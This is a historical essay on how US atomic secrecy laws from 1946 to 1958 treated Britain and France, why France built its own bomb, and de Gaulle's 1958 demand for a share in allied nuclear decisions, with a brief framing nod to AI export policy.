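# France's nuclear force and the Anglo-American nuclear monopoly: how a shut-out ally built its own bomb, and what that suggests about AI

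## What was France shut out of?

France and Britain are the two West European states that built nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Both belonged to NATO, the American-led Atlantic alliance, and scientists from both had worked on the research behind the American bomb of 1945. In 1958 the United States agreed to share weapon designs with Britain but not with France. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, turned down American Polaris missiles in January 1963, and left NATO's military command in 1966 but stayed in the alliance. The French called their arsenal the *force de frappe* (strike force); its later official name is *force de dissuasion* (deterrent force).

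Historians disagree about how far the American refusal explains France's nuclear choices. The question also matters today because the United States has to decide which allies may buy its most advanced AI chips and use its most capable AI models. Any answer depends on exactly what the United States withheld, and from whom. Its 1958 agreement with Britain ruled out any transfer of complete weapons, and France did receive some nuclear help, so the common summary that America gave Britain the bomb and France nothing is wrong about both countries.

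### Materials, warheads and commands

An atomic bomb works by fission. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which split more nuclei. If enough suitable material is packed closely together, the reaction grows into an explosion in about a millionth of a second.

Weapon-makers have relied on two such materials. One is enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the variant (isotope) that splits readily, and a bomb normally needs around 90 per cent. The isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by little more than one per cent. In the 1950s this meant pumping a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, a process called gaseous diffusion. The other material is plutonium, which barely exists in nature. It forms when ordinary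 uranium absorbs neutrons inside a reactor, and chemists then extract it from the highly radioactive spent fuel. France started with the plutonium route, which requires no enrichment plant.

American law and diplomacy treated the warhead, which is the explosive device, separately from the delivery system, which is the aircraft or missile that carries it. The US–UK agreement of 1958, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (1959), defines "atomic weapon" to exclude the means of transporting or propelling it, so long as the two are separable. A missile without its warhead was therefore not an atomic weapon, and Washington could sell an ally the missile while withholding the warhead.

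NATO's integrated command is the alliance's peacetime military structure, in which member states assign forces to allied commanders. The top commander in Europe has always been an American officer. A state can stay in the treaty without taking part in the command, as France did after 1966.

### The French scientists in Canada

In 1939 French physicists were at the front of nuclear research. That spring Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, at the Collège de France in Paris, showed that a uranium nucleus releases several neutrons when it splits, which is what a chain reaction requires. In May they and Francis Perrin filed patents, including one for an explosive. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the French Nuclear Weapons Program* (2006), a collection of declassified documents, traces French interest in a weapon to the same year, when Joliot-Curie and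 other scientists met the managing director of Union Minière, which controlled the Congo's uranium.

The German invasion broke up the team. Joliot-Curie stayed in Paris. Halban and Kowarski escaped to England in June 1940 with about 185 kilograms of heavy water, nearly all the world's stock. Heavy water slows neutrons, which helps a reactor run. At the turn of 1943 the British moved Halban's group to a joint British-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. The physicist Pierre Auger and the chemists Jules Guéron and Bertrand Goldschmidt worked there too. Goldschmidt had already spent several months of 1942 in Chicago with the American group that worked out the chemistry of plutonium. Kowarski joined them in 1944 and led the construction of a small heavy-water reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, which in September 1945 became the first reactor to run outside the United States. None of the five worked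 at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bombs. They came home knowing a good deal about making plutonium but much less about turning it into a weapon.

American officials distrusted the French scientists from the start. At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed not to share atomic information with third parties without each other's consent, and these scientists were citizens of a third country already working inside the project. They answered to a Free French movement that the United States did not yet recognise as a government. Joliot-Curie, their former chief, had joined the Communist Party during the war, and the patents of 1939 gave France a possible commercial claim. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), protested when Halban travelled to Paris in late 1944 and talked to Joliot-Curie, although the British had approved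 the trip.

Groves had more reason for suspicion than he knew. Auger, Guéron and Goldschmidt had decided to tell Charles de Gaulle, head of the French provisional government, about the bomb when he visited Ottawa on 11 July 1944. Guéron spoke to him alone for a few minutes in a back room of the French delegation, and told him that the United States would soon have an entirely new kind of weapon and that France should resume atomic research. This clearly breached wartime secrecy, and it meant that de Gaulle knew of the bomb a year before Hiroshima.

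American suspicion of France led to more active measures as the war ended. According to the National Security Archive, in April 1945 an American-British unit seized Werner Heisenberg, other German physicists and an experimental reactor in an area that French troops were about to control, partly to keep them from the French. Six intelligence reports on French atomic work followed in 1946. One included a rumour that some French scientists were willing to sell the techniques of atomic explosives to a smaller nation. The rumour came from a single unnamed source and is better evidence of American suspicion than of French conduct.

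De Gaulle's government set up the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the French atomic energy commission, on 18 October 1945. Joliot-Curie became its scientific head, and Auger, Goldschmidt, Guéron and Kowarski took posts in it. The CEA was more than nine months old when President Truman signed the American secrecy law of 1946. Conroy, in *D'une république à l'autre*, a history of Franco-American nuclear diplomacy, treats that law as the CEA's justification, which can be true only in hindsight. Conroy quotes Goldschmidt's view that there was no nuclear secret, only techniques that were more or less difficult and slow to bring to industrial scale.

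### The McMahon Act

Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, on 1 August 1946. Several of its provisions together kept U.S. nuclear information from the allies, though no single clause explicitly did so.

Section 5 made it a crime to export plutonium or enriched uranium, or to take part, even indirectly, in producing them abroad. It also barred the new American Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) from distributing them to any foreign government. Section 6 prohibited the transfer of atomic weapons without the Commission's authority, and added that nothing in the clause permitted their export. Section 10 allowed "no exchange of information with other nations" on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also created a category called restricted data, which covered the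 manufacture and use of weapons, the production of bomb material and the generation of atomic power. Anyone who disclosed such data to give an advantage to "any foreign nation", allied or not, faced up to twenty years in prison, or death if a jury found intent to injure the United States and recommended the death penalty.

Under Section 8, a later treaty or agreement approved by the Senate or Congress would override the Act. The 1943 Quebec agreement gave Britain no protection because it was secret, predated the Act and had no such approval. Truman later recalled, in a passage Conroy cites, that the British took the law badly because it cut them off from the results of work they had shared in. The Act shut out both Britain and France in 1946, but Britain lost far more.

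### The revision of 1954

Congress made a first, narrow exception in *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed the United States to share certain restricted data with other nations after a finding by the President. The larger change came after the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs. President Eisenhower argued that it made no sense to withhold information from allies when enemies already had it.

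The Atomic Energy Act of August 1954 opened two channels for nuclear cooperation, one military and one civilian. Eisenhower (1954) explained in his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954* that the United States could now give allies the data they needed to train in the use of atomic weapons, defend against them and judge an aggressor's capabilities. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the 1954 text still barred any data that would reveal important information about the design or fabrication of a weapon's nuclear components. The civilian channel covered reactors and other peaceful uses.

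On paper, the revision treated Britain and France alike. Britain signed agreements under both headings in June 1955. By 1960 France had a bilateral agreement on peaceful uses, under which the United States supplied enriched uranium on condition that it served no military purpose. Conroy's claim that Britain alone drew any concrete benefit from the revision is therefore too strong on the civilian side.

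### The 1958 amendment and "substantial progress"

The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 gave Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, an opportunity to restore the wartime partnership. Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law, and he signed the amendment on 2 July 1958. It set a test for foreign states rather than naming Britain.

Any ally that made "substantial and material contributions" to the common defence could now receive data for defence plans, training, the assessment of enemies and the development of compatible delivery systems. This included some design information, for the amendment struck out the prohibition of 1954. Such an ally could also receive reactors for military use, which in practice meant submarine propulsion, along with their fuel. Data on how to design and make a weapon came under a further condition. Under section 144c of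 the Act, as the U.S. Code still prints it, the United States may exchange such data only where this is necessary to improve the other nation's weapon capability and

> "provided that nation has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons".

*Public Law 85-479* (1958), the amendment, applied the same proviso to the non-nuclear parts of weapons and to uranium or plutonium for use in them. The President also had to find that each arrangement would promote the common defence without unreasonable risk, and Congress could block an agreement by resolution during a sixty-day waiting period.

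The statute does not define "substantial progress", but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress supervised the field, defined it in its report on the bill. A state had to be able to make a variety of weapons on its own, and to have built and run the laboratories, factories and test station that this required. Theoretical knowledge and the testing of a limited number of weapons were not enough. The committee reaffirmed its definition in July 1959, according to a note to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1959).

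Britain passed easily. It had exploded its first bomb on 3 October 1952, and in 1957 it exploded a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off a far larger fusion one. It produced both bomb materials and had a weapons laboratory at Aldermaston and nuclear bombers in service. In July 1958, France had a young plutonium industry and had not yet tested a bomb.

The drafters plainly had Britain in mind. The United States and Britain signed their agreement on 3 July, one day after the amendment became law, and the agreement's preamble repeats the amendment's phrase about substantial progress. Congress had also cut the waiting period to thirty days for the rest of its term, and the agreement entered into force on 4 August.

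Under the agreement (United Nations Treaty Series), each side would give the other classified information needed to improve its design, development and fabrication of weapons. The United States would also sell Britain one complete submarine reactor plant, with fuel for ten years. Neither side would transfer finished weapons. Britain could not pass on what it learned to a third country without American permission, which closed France's most obvious indirect route to the information. A supplement of May 1959, which Macmillan described to Parliament (Hansard, 1959), added the purchase of weapon components other than warheads and the exchange of nuclear materials.

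In April 1960, after two successful French tests in the Sahara, AEC chairman John McCone met the leaders of the CEA in Paris, according to the U.S. State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* (1960). Pierre Couture, the CEA's administrator, asked whether the tests made France eligible and whether the Americans would like to send a mission to look at French progress. McCone replied that the statute and the committee's report ruled out a finding of sufficient progress, and that he saw no advantage in a mission for the time being. He held out some hope that Washington might treat enriched uranium for weapons separately from technical information, but the amendment gave little basis for that hope because it put bomb material under the same proviso as designs.

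A state could thus qualify for help with weapons only after showing that it could manage without it. This made sense as a barrier to new nuclear powers, because a lower threshold would have rewarded any ally that started a programme. Martins writes in *Deterrence* that the French government saw the change as both a favour to Britain and a sign that the United States wanted to prevent proliferation. The wording of the change supports both readings.

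Washington also withheld some help that the statute allowed. The clauses on submarine reactors contained no progress test, so it could lawfully have offered France what it sold to Britain, but it agreed to supply only enriched uranium for a prototype on land. In September 1961, after four French nuclear tests, the President sent Congress a military agreement with France. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard that it resembled those already made with West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Italy, none of which had nuclear weapons of its own.

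| Law | What Britain could obtain | What France could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| McMahon Act, 1946 | No weapons, bomb material or restricted data; no exchange on industrial uses | The same |
| Revision of 1954 | Data for training, defence and judging enemy forces; civilian nuclear help; no weapon designs | The same on paper; in practice mainly civilian help |
| Amendment of 1958 | Weapon designs; a submarine reactor and its fuel; from 1959 also weapon components and nuclear materials; no complete warheads | Data for defence plans, training and compatible delivery systems; enriched uranium for a land-based submarine reactor; no weapon designs or bomb material |

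## Did the exclusion cause the French bomb?

The 1958 amendment, which favoured Britain over France, came too late to explain the French bomb. On 11 April 1958, almost twelve weeks before it became law, the French prime minister, Félix Gaillard, ordered the CEA and the armed forces to be ready for a nuclear test in early 1960. The McMahon Act of 1946 is a more plausible cause, but it applied equally to Italy, Norway and the Netherlands, and none of them built a bomb. Some other factor must have mattered in France, and historians disagree about what it was.

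### The decisions of 1952 to 1958

De Gaulle was out of office from January 1946 until June 1958, so he made none of the decisions that led to Gaillard's order. They were made under the Fourth Republic, a parliamentary regime whose governments seldom lasted a year.

In 1951 Gaillard, the junior minister responsible for the CEA, asked its scientists to choose between plutonium and enriched uranium, because he believed that the CEA's budget would be safe only if research promised industrial results soon. They chose plutonium. Li (2022), in *The Road to Self-Reliance of the First French Atomic Bomb*, attributes the choice to civilian reasoning. The scientists knew little about enrichment, the government was unlikely to pay for a separation plant, and Goldschmidt had brought knowledge of plutonium chemistry back from North America. In July 1952 the National Assembly approved a five-year plan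 worth 37.7 billion francs. It provided for two graphite reactors, which the CEA built at Marcoule in the Rhône valley, and a plant to extract the plutonium. The planners expected about 45 kilograms of plutonium a year, and a bomb takes five to ten kilograms.

Soutou (2011), in *La France et la non-prolifération nucléaire*, sees an obvious military purpose behind the plan. Operators could remove the fuel after a short time without stopping the reactor, before it built up much plutonium-240, an isotope that emits neutrons spontaneously and can set off a bomb too early. Li replies, in effect, that the scientists had no such purpose, since Francis Perrin, the CEA's scientific head, had opposed plutonium-producing reactors in July 1951 because of their possible military use.

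The scientists may well have had civilian reasons for choosing plutonium, but parliament deliberately kept the military option open. The Communists proposed an amendment barring France from making nuclear weapons. Gaillard answered that it would be odd for France to renounce them on principle while so many other countries were making weapons of mass destruction, and the Assembly rejected the amendment by a large majority.

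American policy did affect which material France chose. The United States had bought up the Congo's uranium, so the CEA had to prospect at home, and neither Washington nor London would supply highly enriched uranium for French weapons. That made plutonium the safer route to a bomb, but it does not explain why France wanted one.

Pierre Mendès France, who became prime minister in June 1954, brought the question into government. That autumn he set up two committees, one of which never met. The other, under General Jean Crépin, gave him a plan on 24 December for two large reactors, a research office inside the CEA, a test centre in the Sahara and a network to detect nuclear tests. Two days later Mendès France called the leading ministers and officials to the Foreign Ministry.

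The outcome of the meeting is still disputed. The CEA's official history of its weapons division lists three conclusions: France had to take the decision to launch programmes for nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines, the decision on weapons would stay secret, and the defence minister would put a draft decision to the cabinet. This wording suggests that the decision was still to come, and the cabinet never took it because the government fell in February 1955. *The struggle over the bomb in the French Fourth Republic* (Hymans, 2009) nevertheless treats the meeting as the start of the weapons drive. The best support for that view is that within three days the CEA had a secret bomb office, with the deliberately dull name Bureau d'études générales (general studies office). It had five employees, according to Billaud, who joined it that year, and Journé. Mendès France had authorised preparations,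 and a successor could still have cancelled them without the public noticing.

Later governments continued the programme. On 20 May 1955, under Edgar Faure, the armed forces and the CEA signed an agreement that put 20 billion francs of defence money into a third reactor, a plutonium plant and a nuclear-powered vessel. A secret decree issued the same day set aside 100 billion francs for military uses of atomic energy, more than double the 1952 plan. The secret service helped pay for the bomb office's first site, an estate south of Paris. Under a second agreement, signed on 30 November 1956, the CEA would build a prototype weapon, enrich uranium and carry out test explosions, and the armed forces would provide the logistics. In July 1957 the government chose Reggane, an oasis in the Algerian Sahara, as the test site.

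Gaillard, by then prime minister, gave his order the following April, and his government fell four days later. De Gaulle confirmed the order on 22 July 1958, after the American amendment, but he had inherited the timetable.

### Protection and rank

Two crises gave French leaders reason to doubt that the United States would stand by them. In the spring of 1954 Vietnamese forces besieged and overran the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and the United States did not send its bombers. According to Mediapart's *Dien Bien Phu* (2014), which draws on the historian Julian Jackson, a senior French diplomat remembered the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asking the French foreign minister whether he would like two atomic bombs. The story rests on that diplomat's memory, and France received no bombs. In the autumn of 1956, after Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France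 attacked it by secret arrangement with Israel. The Soviet Union threatened nuclear retaliation, and the United States put financial pressure on Britain until it stopped the attack.

The Suez crisis led politicians who had opposed a French bomb to support it. Guy Mollet, the Socialist prime minister, had told the National Assembly that he would make every effort to keep France from producing nuclear weapons. The American embassy learned in December that he had probably changed his mind. According to an embassy official in Isenbergh (1956), *Memorandum for Gerard Smith*, the defence minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, told the ambassador that virtually all the significant political groups now agreed on producing the weapons. Bourgès-Maunoury was a leading advocate of the bomb and may have exaggerated, but Li, citing a CIA bulletin of May 1957, also finds that most French parties were in favour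 by then.

The reactors, the bomb office and the 100 billion francs all came before Suez, so Suez cannot explain them. The defeat at Dien Bien Phu fits the chronology better, but the argument for a bomb had begun before that too. In March 1954, while the garrison was still holding out, General Paul Ely, chief of the general staff, told his minister that nuclear weapons had become a decisive test of whether a country was a great power.

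Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that a state builds the bomb if it faces a serious threat that no ally reliably covers, and if it is strong enough, or well enough protected, to finish before an enemy attacks to stop it. France easily met the second condition, since NATO protected it throughout. The first is harder to establish for 1954. Indochina lay outside the area that NATO had promised to defend, and American troops stood in Germany between France and the Soviet army. Doubt about the defence of France itself became much more reasonable after October 1957, when Sputnik showed that Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach American cities. Security therefore better explains why French governments continued the programme than why they started it.

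French diplomats were not convinced that the bomb had made the country safer. Two weeks after the first test, *Reflections on France's isolated pursuit of the constitution of an autonomous "deterrent"* (1960), a paper written for the foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, said that France had no hope of having even a minor deterrent by 1963–64.

Ely's argument about rank has more support. Vaïsse (1992), in *Le choix atomique de la France (1945-1958)*, concludes that competition among allies weighed more heavily than the threat from the enemy. Britain already had a bomb, and France was losing its empire. Politique internationale's *Le parachute de secours* describes the programme of 1952–54 as an attempt to raise France's standing within NATO, whereas de Gaulle later spoke of independence. Fourth Republic leaders also wanted a share in directing the alliance's strategy and support for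 their interests in the Mediterranean and the Middle East. By 1958, Vaïsse (2009) writes, the Suez crisis, American pressure over a European army and American support for decolonisation had produced a crisis of confidence in the alliance.

American exclusion could matter more in this explanation than in any other, since access to nuclear secrets was itself a mark of rank. But Britain, the ally France most wanted to match, had built its bomb while the McMahon Act shut it out too. A French minister could therefore envy the British bomb of 1952 without feeling that Washington had treated Britain better. Soutou calls the American refusal to cooperate a major cause of irritation, but he connects it to later decisions, saying it contributed to France's refusal to sign the test-ban treaty of 1963 and the non-proliferation treaty of 1968.

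### Germany and the European treaties

In the early 1950s the most direct threat to a French bomb was the treaty for a European Defence Community, signed in 1952. It would have merged the forces of France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries into a common army, so that West Germany could rearm without having an army of its own. It would also have limited each member to producing 500 grams of plutonium a year, about a hundredth of what France was planning. The limit was meant to keep West Germany from building a bomb, but the treaty was based on equal rights, so France would have had to accept it too. De Gaulle attacked the treaty in April 1954 for taking away France's own army and all access to nuclear arms.

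The French parliament rejected the treaty on 30 August 1954. Soutou calls the plutonium clause one of the essential reasons for the rejection, and the least known. It is hard to say how many votes the clause changed, because German soldiers and the loss of a national army already gave many deputies enough reason to vote no.

West Germany rearmed anyway under the Paris Accords of October 1954, by which it joined NATO and gave up the right to make nuclear weapons. The National Assembly rejected German rearmament on 24 December and approved it on 30 December. Mendès France held his nuclear meeting between the two votes. The timing suggests that ministers wanted to keep a lead over a neighbour that was about to have an army again.

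The argument resumed over Euratom, the atomic energy community that the same six countries founded in 1957. Early drafts would have banned military nuclear work, or made a member ask the others before starting a bomb programme. Washington favoured such limits, but the French delegation refused them. According to CVCE, a research centre on European integration, this upset the West Germans, who thought that French demands broke the rule of equal treatment and feared that France would use military secrecy to escape inspection. Despite his promises to the Assembly, Mollet instructed his negotiators that Euratom must not hinder a French bomb. The final treaty exempted military material from its controls.

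Fear of Germany persisted after France had the bomb. In March 1960 Couve de Murville advised against removing Euratom's controls on uranium, partly because they helped France check that West Germany was keeping its promise. The fear may have had little basis. Badalassi and Gloriant, in *France, Germany, and Nuclear Deterrence*, report Andreas Lutsch's finding that West Germany had no national nuclear ambition under its first chancellor, Konrad Adenauer. But the French decision depended on what French ministers believed at the time. In these disputes they were defending an existing programme, so the treaties do more to explain why France refused to give up the option than why it had wanted it.

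### Politicians and officials

Hymans traces the French bomb to politicians' ideas of the nation. He divides them into "Europeans", who saw France as opposed to Germany but weaker, and "nationalists", who also saw the two as opposed but thought France at least Germany's equal. The Europeans, who dominated the Fourth Republic, were hostile to a bomb, while the nationalists, including Mendès France and de Gaulle, wanted one. Hymans concludes that the French bomb was far from inevitable, and that the establishment several times came close to signing away the right to build it. American secrecy plays almost no part in his theory, because these politicians measured France against Germany.

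The division fits Mendès France well but others less well. Gaillard had been chief aide to Jean Monnet, the planner of European integration, yet he launched the plutonium plan and gave the order for the test. Mollet negotiated Euratom and then accepted the bomb. Either the labels fit these men badly or events like Suez could override their convictions.

The politicians may also have mattered less than the officials who served them. Lawrence Scheinman's *Atomic Energy Policy in France under the Fourth Republic* (1965) gives the main role to a small group of administrators, officers and politicians around the CEA, who moved the work forward while cabinets avoided a clear choice. The CEA answered directly to the prime minister and, according to Billaud and Journé, had unusual autonomy. Pierre Guillaumat was its administrator from 1951 to 1958, through many changes of government. He led the opposition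 to the plutonium limit and the early Euratom drafts, and he chose Colonel Albert Buchalet, a wartime colleague from the Free French secret service, to run the bomb office. According to Académie de l'air et de l'espace (2020), he also started the first Marcoule reactors in 1954 to make military-quality plutonium, on the advice of the physicist Yves Rocard, although the plan parliament had approved did not mention weapons.

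This explains why the programme survived so many changes of government. Ministers still mattered, because they signed the agreements of 1955 and 1956 and found the money. The CEA was not unanimous either, as Perrin's objections showed.

The officials also influenced how the story was later told. Maguire, Evangelista and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 15-17*, discuss the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who accuses many French scholars of being too close to the government and too ready to accept its case for the bomb. Li notes similar criticism of the research group that Vaïsse led. The CEA itself published the history that praises its foresight. Accounts of a steady national purpose from 1952 to 1960 therefore deserve some scepticism. Scheinman's picture of officials advancing under hesitant cabinets better fits the unfinished decision of December 1954.

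### The project with West Germany and Italy

Exclusion had a clearer effect on France's choice of partners. According to CVCE's *Le projet d'usine européenne de séparation isotopique*, France asked from the start of the Euratom talks that the six countries build a uranium enrichment plant together, so that Europe would not depend on others for a material useful in both power stations and bombs. In October 1956 France agreed to help Israel build a reactor and a plutonium extraction plant, chiefly to secure Israel's part in the Suez attack. France also gained technically, since the Israelis had sold it a new process for making heavy water.

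In the most ambitious scheme, France, West Germany and Italy agreed in 1957 and 1958 to work together on arms, including nuclear ones. They were influenced by Soviet nuclear progress and Sputnik. Soutou confirms that they planned an enrichment plant but says it is uncertain how much further they meant to go. France would have made the weapons and given its partners some access to them, either through a dual-key system, in which neither side could fire without the other, or by storing the bombs in peacetime and handing them over in a crisis. The partners would have paid part of the cost, and the Germans were strong in chemistry and precision machine tools.

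The more cautious participants wanted only to use the project to bargain with Washington. They hoped the prospect of a European bomb would persuade the United States to supply Europe with nuclear weapons.

Washington knew of Franco-German weapons work by August 1957, when *Letter from Max Isenbergh, Special Assistant for Atomic Energy, to Robert Schaetzel* (Isenbergh, 1957) enclosed a paper on it. In January 1958 the French, German and Italian defence ministers announced joint work on tanks, aircraft and anti-tank weapons. *L'accord franco-germano-italien est contraire à l'esprit de l'UEO* (Wetz, 1958), in *Le Monde*, reported British complaints that nobody had told Western European Union, which supervised German rearmament. Some French diplomats were uneasy too. A telegram from US Embassy Paris (1958) recorded the private misgivings of Jean Laloy, who ran European affairs at the French Foreign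 Ministry.

De Gaulle stopped the nuclear talks as soon as he returned to power in June 1958. Soutou calls it his first foreign policy decision. Interest in jointly owned nuclear weapons continued in Rome, where the *Ministry of Defense Memorandum to the Minister of Defense Andreotti* (1960) was still gathering reports on them in May 1960.

The episode is evidence against the view that France built the bomb mainly out of fear of a German one, or mainly in response to American exclusion. French ministers offered the Germans access to a bomb, which they would hardly have done if a German bomb had been their main fear. De Gaulle gave up the best available substitute for American help and kept the national programme going at full speed, which is odd if the programme was mainly a response to exclusion. In November 1959 he told officers at the École militaire in Paris that the defence of France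 had to be French, and that France needed a nuclear strike force able to act on its behalf.

### If Washington had shared with France

Treating France the same as Britain from 1946 onwards would have changed less than it seems, because American law denied weapon designs to Britain too until the summer of 1958. France would still have had no American designs at the time of Mendès France's meeting, the agreements of 1955–56, Suez and Gaillard's order. The British example also offers little support for the idea that an ally with access to American designs stops wanting its own bomb. Britain, which had built its bomb while shut out, kept making its own warheads after it gained access.

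A more generous offer to France before 1956 might have had more effect. According to Isenbergh, the American ambassador thought after his talk with Bourgès-Maunoury that special training for French forces, or even French custody of American-made weapons, had become much less likely to persuade France to give up production. This implies that such offers would have stood a better chance before Suez, when Mollet still opposed production. But these were offers of American weapons in return for French restraint. Britain received help in 1958 with making better weapons of its own, and the same help would have brought France a bomb sooner.

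Most of the French motives would have survived an American decision to share weapon designs. Sharing them would not have obliged an American president to risk war for France, and at Suez the United States gave Britain, its closest ally, no more support than it gave France. West Germany would still have rearmed, and French ministers would still have resisted European treaties that put the two countries on the same footing. De Gaulle and Mendès France would have held the same idea of France. Guillaumat and his colleagues would have had the same reactors and better information about how to make a weapon from the plutonium.

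Sharing would have weakened rivalry with Britain more than any other French motive, but only in part. It would have spared France the humiliation of 1958, but Britain owed its rank to a bomb it had made itself, and France could not have matched that by buying American weapons. Sharing would have done more to undercut the joint project with West Germany and Italy. The project's cautious backers wanted it mainly to press Washington for weapons, and they would have had little reason to sign if the United States had already been willing to provide them.

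## What did de Gaulle ask for in 1958, and why was he refused?

On 5 July 1958, two days after the United States and Britain signed their agreement to share weapon designs, de Gaulle met the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in Paris. Goodman (1967) describes the exchange in *de Gaulle's NATO policy in perspective*. De Gaulle wanted his people to "believe again that France is a great power". Dulles warned of serious strains in NATO if France set itself above West Germany and Italy. De Gaulle answered that the Germans and Italians did not seem upset by Britain's special position.

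In September de Gaulle put his claim in writing. He wanted a share in decisions, including the decision to use American nuclear weapons. He did not ask for warhead designs or bomb material, the help that Britain was getting after the July amendment.

### The memorandum of 17 September

The memorandum to Eisenhower and Macmillan is dated 17 September, but de Gaulle sent it a week later, as Papastamkou (2010) notes in *De la crise au Liban au mémorandum du 17 septembre 1958*. He took his argument from that summer's crises. American troops had landed in Lebanon on 15 July and British troops in Jordan two days later, and the United States was facing China in the Taiwan Strait. France had learned of the Lebanon landing only just in time and had no warning of the one in Jordan. De Gaulle complained that the allies shared the risks of such actions but not the decisions. The text, published as de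 Gaulle's *Lettre et mémorandum du général de Gaulle au général Eisenhower* (1958), has four numbered points:

1. NATO covered too little of the world. Events in the Middle East and Africa directly affected Europe, and France had responsibilities in Africa, the Indian Ocean and the Pacific. The allies had left world strategy to Washington because they expected the American atomic monopoly to last, and it was over.
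2. France must belong directly to a new organisation for world politics and strategy. Its members would take joint decisions on questions of world security. They would also draw up strategic plans and, if necessary, carry them out, above all for the use of nuclear weapons. Commands for the Arctic, the Atlantic, the Pacific and the Indian Ocean could come under it.
3. France regarded this organisation as indispensable. From now on, any development of its part in NATO would depend on it, and if necessary France would invoke Article 12 of the treaty, which dealt with revision.
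4. The United States, Britain and France should start talks in Washington as soon as possible, through their ambassadors and the Standing Group, a committee of senior officers from the three countries that already sat at the top of NATO's military structure.

The threat in the third point was limited, because de Gaulle put conditions only on increases in France's contribution. Article 12 allowed any member to call for a review of the treaty from August 1959, when it would have been in force for ten years.

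De Gaulle wanted more say over nuclear weapons than Britain had. Truman and Churchill had agreed in January 1952 that their governments would jointly decide on the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency, but this gave Britain no formal say over bombs launched from anywhere else. De Gaulle wanted a say wherever the bombs were launched from, and made this explicit in October 1960. In a public statement quoted by Goodman, he said the free world should drop no atomic bombs unless France "should have accepted it".

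Papastamkou finds a more pressing motive in Algeria, where France had been fighting an independence movement, the FLN, since 1954. De Gaulle sent the memorandum shortly after the FLN had formed a provisional government and he had failed to open ceasefire talks with it. She has little doubt that he wanted above all to secure allied support for French primacy in North Africa. His foreign minister, Couve de Murville, recalled that when de Gaulle offered him the post, they talked mostly about Algeria. If Papastamkou is right, France's nuclear exclusion had little to do with the memorandum's timing.

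### Consultation without an institution

Eisenhower replied on 20 October. According to Goodman, he agreed that the threat was worldwide but pointed out that France could already help plan a global defence through NATO and SEATO, the pact for South-East Asia. He said the United States could not adopt a system that made its other allies feel that "basic decisions affecting their own vital interests" were being made without them. He invited de Gaulle to discuss the matter further.

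Eisenhower had good reason to worry about the other allies. Paul-Henri Spaak, then NATO's secretary general, was convinced they would revolt. In his memoirs, *Combats inachevés* (Spaak, 1969), he pointed out that Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal also had colonies in Africa and Asia. Senior West German diplomats told Goodman that their country supplied more troops to NATO than any other European member and deserved at least an equal voice. Spaak also thought the new body would not work, because de Gaulle was unlikely to accept being outvoted by the Americans and the British, and the three would get little done if they all had to agree. The Standing Group was a discouraging precedent, since its three members had been unable to agree on any advice about strategy.

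Washington tried to consult de Gaulle without creating a formal institution for it. In December 1958 Robert Murphy, a senior State Department official, met the French and British ambassadors twice. The French ambassador, Hervé Alphand, asked for joint planning of nuclear strategy worldwide. By then the proposals had leaked. *De Gaulle's Plans For Western Directorate*, a press dispatch of 8 December in Papers Past, described a "Three Power Political Directorate", though de Gaulle had not used the word "directorate". When Dulles saw him a week later, de Gaulle said that the world situation was too critical for "playing political games with committees".

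The talks continued all the same, with two meetings on the Far East in February 1959 and four days on Africa in April. The Americans and the British then offered more talks on Africa, between military experts, but the French did not respond. De Gaulle had already told Dulles that a common policy in North Africa "would necessarily be a French policy". This left little to negotiate, because the United States did not support French policy in Algeria.

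De Gaulle restated his case on 25 May 1959 in a *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower*. He wrote that a nuclear war started by either side would expose France to "total and immediate destruction", so France had to take part in any allied decision to use nuclear weapons. Douglas Dillon summed up de Gaulle's demands in his *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower* as nuclear cooperation with a say in the use of the weapons, a common policy for areas such as Africa, and organised three-power consultation on the whole world. "We are unwilling or unable to meet fully these requests," he wrote. He doubted that any letter could satisfy de Gaulle, but feared that an outright refusal might provoke him into "drastic unilateral actions", so he suggested a brief, friendly acknowledgement and a later meeting. Eisenhower followed this advice closely in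 his *Letter From President Eisenhower to President de Gaulle*, delivered on 8 June.

The two presidents met in Paris that September. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Eisenhower promised never to start a nuclear war without consulting his principal allies, except in response to a surprise attack. He offered a direct telephone line like the one between Washington and London, but thought the consultations would be very difficult to "institutionalize".

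In June 1960 de Gaulle again asked for an equal voice in decisions on nuclear weapons. On 2 August Eisenhower proposed a three-power military committee on global strategy, and complained that France had left its seat in the planned talks on Africa empty for a year and a half. In a letter that month, de Gaulle dismissed the proposal as too restrictive, called NATO's military integration "unacceptable" to France, and proposed that the three leaders meet in September to reorganise the alliance. Eisenhower replied that de Gaulle had twice promised a detailed plan for that reorganisation but had never sent one.

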